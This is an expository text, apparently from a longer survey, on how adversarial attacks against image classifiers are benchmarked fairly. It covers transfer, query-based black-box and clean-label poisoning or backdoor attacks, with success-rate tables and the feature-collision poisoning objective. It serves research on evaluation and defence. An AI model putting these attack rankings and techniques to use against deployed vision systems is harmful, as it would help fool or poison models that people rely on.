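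This matters because the online leaderboard described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, is continuously updated. A new attack changes the reference and everyone's scores, without anyone having to rerun the old attacks. A score copied from the leaderboard therefore needs a date and a list of the attacks included. The smallest successful change an attack finds for each image stays the same when new attacks are added, and anyone can use it to recalculate the scores or compare two attacks at a single limit.

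## Do transfer, black-box and poisoning attacks keep their rank under equal conditions?

Attackers who can't see inside a victim model can still transfer adversarial examples from a surrogate model, send the victim queries, or poison its training data. When researchers re-tested these three kinds of attack on image classifiers, some attacks of each kind lost the lead they had in earlier papers. The earlier comparisons were unequal mainly because transfer attacks were run with different settings, query attackers had different information, and poisoning attacks were tested under different conditions.

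### Transfer attacks: one copy against twenty

A transfer attack usually runs a step-by-step method such as PGD on the surrogate. The risk is that the image comes to exploit quirks of the surrogate that the victim doesn't share. Many attacks reduce this risk by altering the image at random before they calculate each gradient, and some average over several altered copies:

g = (1 ÷ m) × Σ ∇L(Tᵢ(x))

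Here x is the current image, Tᵢ(x) is its i-th altered copy, m is the number of copies and ∇L is the gradient of the surrogate's loss. Each extra copy requires another forward and backward pass. DI, the earliest attack of this kind, resizes the image at random and pads its edges. Its inventors used one copy. The inventors of several later attacks used more copies but compared their results with those of one-copy DI.

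In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two attacks, DI and the later VT, by building adversarial images on the Inception-v3 classifier and testing them on ResNet-50. VT succeeded on 68.6% of images using 20 copies of each, while DI succeeded on 65.4% using one. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded on 76.5%, about 8 points more than VT.

This was part of a re-test of 23 attacks against 11 defences. Zhao and colleagues sorted the attacks into five categories by what each one changes. Four of the categories cover attacks that change the gradient (for example, by adding momentum), the input image, which features are disrupted in the surrogate's middle layers, or the surrogate itself. The fifth covers generative attacks, which replace the whole procedure with a trained network that produces the changes to the image in one pass. The team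 stripped each attack to its core technique and compared it with others in its category under the same key settings. With five copies each and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attacks that alter the input had the following success rates.

| Attack | Alteration | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-19 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | Resize and pad | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
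| TI (2019) | Shift | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 |
| SI (2020) | Scale pixel values | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
| VT (2021) | Add noise | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| Admix (2021) | Mix in another photograph | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 |
| PGD | None | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |

DI beat all its successors on all four victims, and Admix, one of the two newest, came last among the five. Random variation in the attacks is unlikely to explain this, because no attack's success rate had a standard deviation above 1.3 points in five repeats on 1,000 images. That figure doesn't include variation from the choice of images or models.

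Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety of its altered copies. They measured how much each alteration changes the surrogate's score for its predicted label and found a change of 0.23 for DI but only 0.0017 for the runner-up, TI. The explanation is incomplete, because VT changes the score less than SI does but still beat SI on every victim in the table.

DI also did not lead in every test. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images by adding noise and then removing it, VT succeeded on 19.1% of images and DI on 16.1%. Attacks from other categories often did much better than either. CDA, a generative attack, fooled Inception-v3 on 97.8% of images, but against a defence called NRP it succeeded on only 3.9%, while DI succeeded on 81.4%.

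CDA's images were also easier to spot, even though every attack had the same limit on how far it could change any pixel. On LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, CDA scored 0.337 and DI scored 0.176. Setting the same pixel limit therefore doesn't ensure that attacks are equally visible.

### New plus old against old

Transfer attacks are easy to combine because many of them change different parts of the same procedure. An author can therefore add a new idea to an older attack and compare the combination with the older attack alone. Almost any useful addition would win that comparison, so a win shows that the new idea helps, but not that it helps more than other additions an attacker could have chosen.

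Admix usually includes SI, but when Zhao and colleagues tested the mixing alone, it trailed SI on all four victim models in the table.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, a benchmark covering more than 30 methods and 25 models, and identifies two kinds of unfair comparison. The first is the one that affected DI. The second involves VT, IR and TAIG, which average many gradients per step. For each of these attacks, Li and colleagues built a simple competitor that made the same random alterations and the same number of backward passes but left out the attack's own idea. All three did better on average than the published attacks, so most of the attacks' success may have come from the extra altered copies.

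The second problem is that authors often test an idea only on top of a weak basic method. Li and colleagues tried many combinations of existing techniques and found one much stronger than the basic method. It uses noise, dropped patches, DI, TI and a form of momentum. They then added newer methods to both the basic method and the strong combination. The next table gives the victims' average accuracy over ten choices of surrogate, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

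| Added method | On the plain method (%) | On the strong method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 42.4 |
| ILA++ (2020) | 79.9 | 41.5 |
| FIA (2021) | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| NAA (2022) | 72.7 | 42.6 |

Adding NAA to the plain method lowers accuracy by 19 points, but adding it to the strong method gives no improvement, and adding FIA to the strong method makes the attack 12 points worse. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, since Li and colleagues tuned the added methods for each surrogate on 500 separate images. The tuning used the victims' results, which a real attacker wouldn't have, but the main conclusions also held on 15 other victims.

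A similar reversal happened among methods that retrain the surrogate. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, victims attacked with the plain method kept 47.5% accuracy under RFA and 63.4% under MoreBayesian. With the strong method, they kept 43.0% under RFA and 27.1% under MoreBayesian, so RFA went from leading by 16 points to trailing by 16. The same four researchers had invented MoreBayesian, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation. In a 2026 benchmark by another team, which offers some support, MoreBayesian had the highest average success rate of eight attacks that use several surrogates.

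### What a hundred attacks on one test bed revealed

That benchmark comes from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks in six categories and gave them the same 1,000 images and the same limit on pixel changes. Most of the attacks in its tables used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The reported success rates are averages over 13 models, including the surrogate itself and five defences.

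They found that newer attacks often did worse than older ones of the same kind. VT combined with momentum averaged 52.7%, and ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks in their table that were published later had lower averages. One of them, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3%, less than the 38.3% for momentum alone.

Wang and colleagues describe two practices that let this happen. Some authors left out relevant baselines from their own category. Others compared an attack that alters the input with attacks that only change the gradient, even though altering the input often works better regardless of the details. The researchers recommend comparing attacks within a category, then testing how well they combine with attacks from other categories.

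In Wang and colleagues' tests, Admix averaged 56.6% and DI 49.6%, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' results. The number of copies probably explains much of the difference. DI's original form uses one copy and Admix's uses several, and Wang and colleagues don't describe giving them the same number. They also tested DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies and is therefore close to DI with more copies. DEM scored 68.1%, well above Admix, and seven of the 15 input-altering attacks listed after DEM scored lower than it.

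There has still been real progress. The best recent attack of this kind, OPS, averaged 91.2%, and it succeeded on 88.9% of images against DiffPure, compared with 35.6% for DEM. But the benchmark doesn't equalise computation, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks gain strength by calculating more gradients. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of OPS's lead would remain if DEM had the same number of passes.

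Two smaller differences between papers can also distort comparisons. Recent versions of the standard ResNet models are harder to attack than earlier ones, so a success rate copied from an old paper may have been measured on an easier target with the same name. Some authors test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them.

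### Equal steps are not equal effort

Authors often give every attack the same number of steps, commonly ten. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks which only add momentum peak within ten steps and may then get worse, as the image adapts too closely to the surrogate. Most other attacks need more steps, so stopping every attack at ten favours the momentum attacks. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave momentum attacks ten steps and the other step-by-step attacks 50 in their main test.

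Some attacks also take longer per step than others. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compared transfer attacks that had to make the victim model give one particular wrong label. After 100 steps each, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DI, was slightly behind SMI-FGSM. But it ran nearly twice as fast, and it was ahead when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% with a long enough run.

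Running an attack for more steps doesn't always make it more successful. Against a model trained to resist attack, one attack's success rate peaked at around ten steps and then fell. The attacker can't detect that peak from results on the surrogate, which are misleading. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogate reached 100% almost at once, while success on the victim was still low, and the surrogate's loss kept rising long after the victim's error rate had peaked.

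### Query attacks: who gets the surrogates?

Attackers who can query the victim also differ in what they know. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by four questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Can the attacker query the victim before the final attempt? | No, or yes |
| What does the victim return? | Only a label, scores for the top few labels, or all scores |
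| How far does the attacker's data overlap with the victim's training data? | Not at all, partly, or completely |
| Is there enough of it to train a useful model? | No, or yes |

The second question applies only to attackers who can send queries, so there are 24 combinations. The survey found published attacks for only half of them. It also records whether the attacker has a pretrained surrogate, because such a model gives the attacker information about its training data even if the attacker has no data of their own.

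Two attacks in different cells of this table can't be compared fairly, because one attacker knows more than the other. The attack ODS-RGF, for example, uses several surrogates to choose which changes to try on the victim. In the paper that introduced it, it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, the random method described earlier, which uses no surrogates.

Suya and colleagues repeated the experiment but gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They prepared images on the surrogates, tried them on the victim, and ran the Square Attack only on the images that failed.

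| Attack | Uses the surrogates? | Success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100 | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7 | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100 | 117 |

ODS-RGF had needed about half as many queries as its competitor, but when both had the same information, it needed more than ten times as many. The ODS-RGF paper could have included this baseline, since the idea behind it had appeared in an earlier paper by Suya. Tuning the plain Square Attack for longer would not have made the original comparison fair, because no setting can make up for the lack of four surrogates.

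The stronger baseline seems to have won because most images transferred at once. If an image that transfers takes one query and the rest take 2,317 on average, an overall average of 117 means that about 95% of images transferred. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which attack searches better once transfer has failed. A researcher could test this by having ODS-RGF try transfer first too, then comparing the attacks on the remaining images.

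More information doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues let attackers see the victim's top label and its score. The existing attack for this situation, a version of NES, did worse than their adaptation of the Square Attack. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, beat both over most of the range of query budgets. An attack that uses the score should therefore have to beat attacks that ignore it, because the same attacker could run either. A fair set of baselines includes every attack possible with the available information, and older attacks may need adapting to make full use of it.

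The largest of these comparisons, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), implements 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks in shared code. It reports 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, each of one attack on one victim model under one set of conditions. It ranks attacks separately by whether the victim returns labels or scores, so attacks that receive only labels are not ranked against attacks that receive scores.

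The leading attack on victims that return scores is MCG, which uses surrogates. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks generally use queries more efficiently than attacks without surrogates. This helps an attacker who has a surrogate, but a lead over the plain Square Attack wouldn't establish that MCG has the better method, as the example of ODS-RGF shows. That would require comparing MCG with a Square Attack that uses the same surrogates.

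### Poisoning attacks: four papers, four tests

In the poisoning attacks considered here, the attacker slightly alters some training images but leaves their labels correct. The attacker wants the trained model to give a chosen wrong label either to one particular image, called the target, or to any image that carries a trigger patch.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, examined four such attacks. Feature collision, or FC, starts from an ordinary training image b and looks for an altered version x that minimises

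‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

where t is the target and f gives a network's internal description of an image. The first term makes x resemble the target to the network, and the second keeps it looking like b to a person. A model that learns b's label for x is then likely to give the target that label too. Convex polytope, or CP, instead surrounds the target, so that its internal description is a weighted average of those of several altered images. The other two attacks, CLBD and HTBD, use triggers.

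The inventors had tested these attacks under very different conditions. FC and CP attacked models that had already been trained and were then trained a little more on poisoned data, while CLBD attacked models trained from scratch. CP could change each pixel by at most 25.5 (on a scale of 0 to 255), but FC had no fixed limit, only the penalty in its formula. CP's inventors had compared their attack with that version of FC, so the two had never been compared under equal conditions.

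Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced one of the original set-ups for each attack and then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials per test.

| Condition | FC (%) | CP (%) | CLBD (%) | HTBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser, normalisation and augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
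| First training on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim of a different design from the surrogate | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

FC leads in the first two rows, CP in the next three and CLBD in the last. Some figures don't change because the original test already met the condition. For example, CP's original test used a ResNet-18, and CLBD's used a victim that differed from its surrogate.

The second row combines several changes. Normalisation puts pixel values on a common scale, and augmentation randomly flips and crops the training images. The optimiser is also the standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whereas the original tests of FC and CP used Adam. With normalisation and augmentation but still using Adam, FC fell to 42% and CP to 37%. Switching to SGD then lowered CP to 12% (the main text says 19%) but raised FC slightly, to 51%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models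 trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but in these tests that was true only for CP.

### One per cent of how many images?

Poisoning papers usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. With 5 altered images among 500, CP succeeded 100% of the time and FC 46%. With 500 among 50,000, FC succeeded 78% of the time and CP 26%. CLBD's success rate rose from 6% to 92% over the same range. Two papers with the same 1% budget but different dataset sizes could therefore rank FC and CP in opposite orders.

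The comparison between these two attacks was also unequal in a way that resembles the ODS-RGF case. CP's inventors had shown that it works better when the attacker prepares the images on several surrogates, but they hadn't fully tested FC that way. Schwarzschild and colleagues did, and with 250 altered images and victims the attacker had never seen, using several surrogates raised CP's success rate from 5% to 37% and FC's from 17% to 69%. With 50 altered images, the two were about level, at 22% for CP and 19.5% for FC.

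The original experiments were also small, with 30 trials for FC, 50 for CP and ten for HTBD on CIFAR-10. With ten trials, a measured success rate of 69% has a standard error of about 15 points. The FC and CP experiments used only a few pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes to be misclassified as frogs. This doesn't seem to have inflated their results, because both attacks did slightly better on random pairs.

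### Ranks on the shared poisoning benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a shared benchmark and added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. Every attack may change pixels by at most 8 and gets the same randomly chosen targets and training images. All models train with SGD, normalisation and augmentation. In the tests that start from a pretrained model, the pretraining data doesn't overlap with the poisoned data.

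| Attack | CIFAR-10, known model (%) | CIFAR-10, unknown model (%) | CIFAR-10, from scratch (%) | TinyImageNet, known model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 |
| CP | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | Not tested | 26 | Not tested |
| CLBD | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| HTBD | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 |

The four older attacks had succeeded 69% to 92% of the time in their original set-ups, but they almost never worked when the victim trained from scratch. The two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, were clearly stronger in some tests, so part of the progress claimed in this field is real, but neither was best everywhere. Bullseye Polytope was clearly the strongest when the attacker knew the model, but it nearly always failed when a CIFAR-10 victim trained from scratch. Only Witches' Brew had much success in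 that setting, and its success rate ranged from 45% on a ResNet-18, the design the attacker had access to, down to 8% on a VGG11.

The order of FC and CP reversed again. CP led by 11 points on CIFAR-10, but with 100 trials each, that gap could be luck. FC led on TinyImageNet by 35 points, which is too much to be luck. When the attacker didn't know the model, the gaps on CIFAR-10 were too small to support any ranking.

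Testing every attack under the same conditions makes the results comparable, but those conditions may not suit every attack. CLBD, for example, fell from 86% to 10% when the limit on pixel changes was lowered from 16 to 8 and nothing else changed. CLBD's inventors had considered a limit of 8, but on CIFAR-10 CP's inventors had tested nothing below 25.5 and HTBD's nothing below 16. The benchmark therefore holds CP and HTBD to a stricter limit than their inventors did. Relaxing the limit for only one attack would make the comparison unequal, as with the stronger triggers in Lukas and Kerschbaum's study. A researcher can instead keep the limit and report the attack as weak, or relax it for every attack and report both sets of results.
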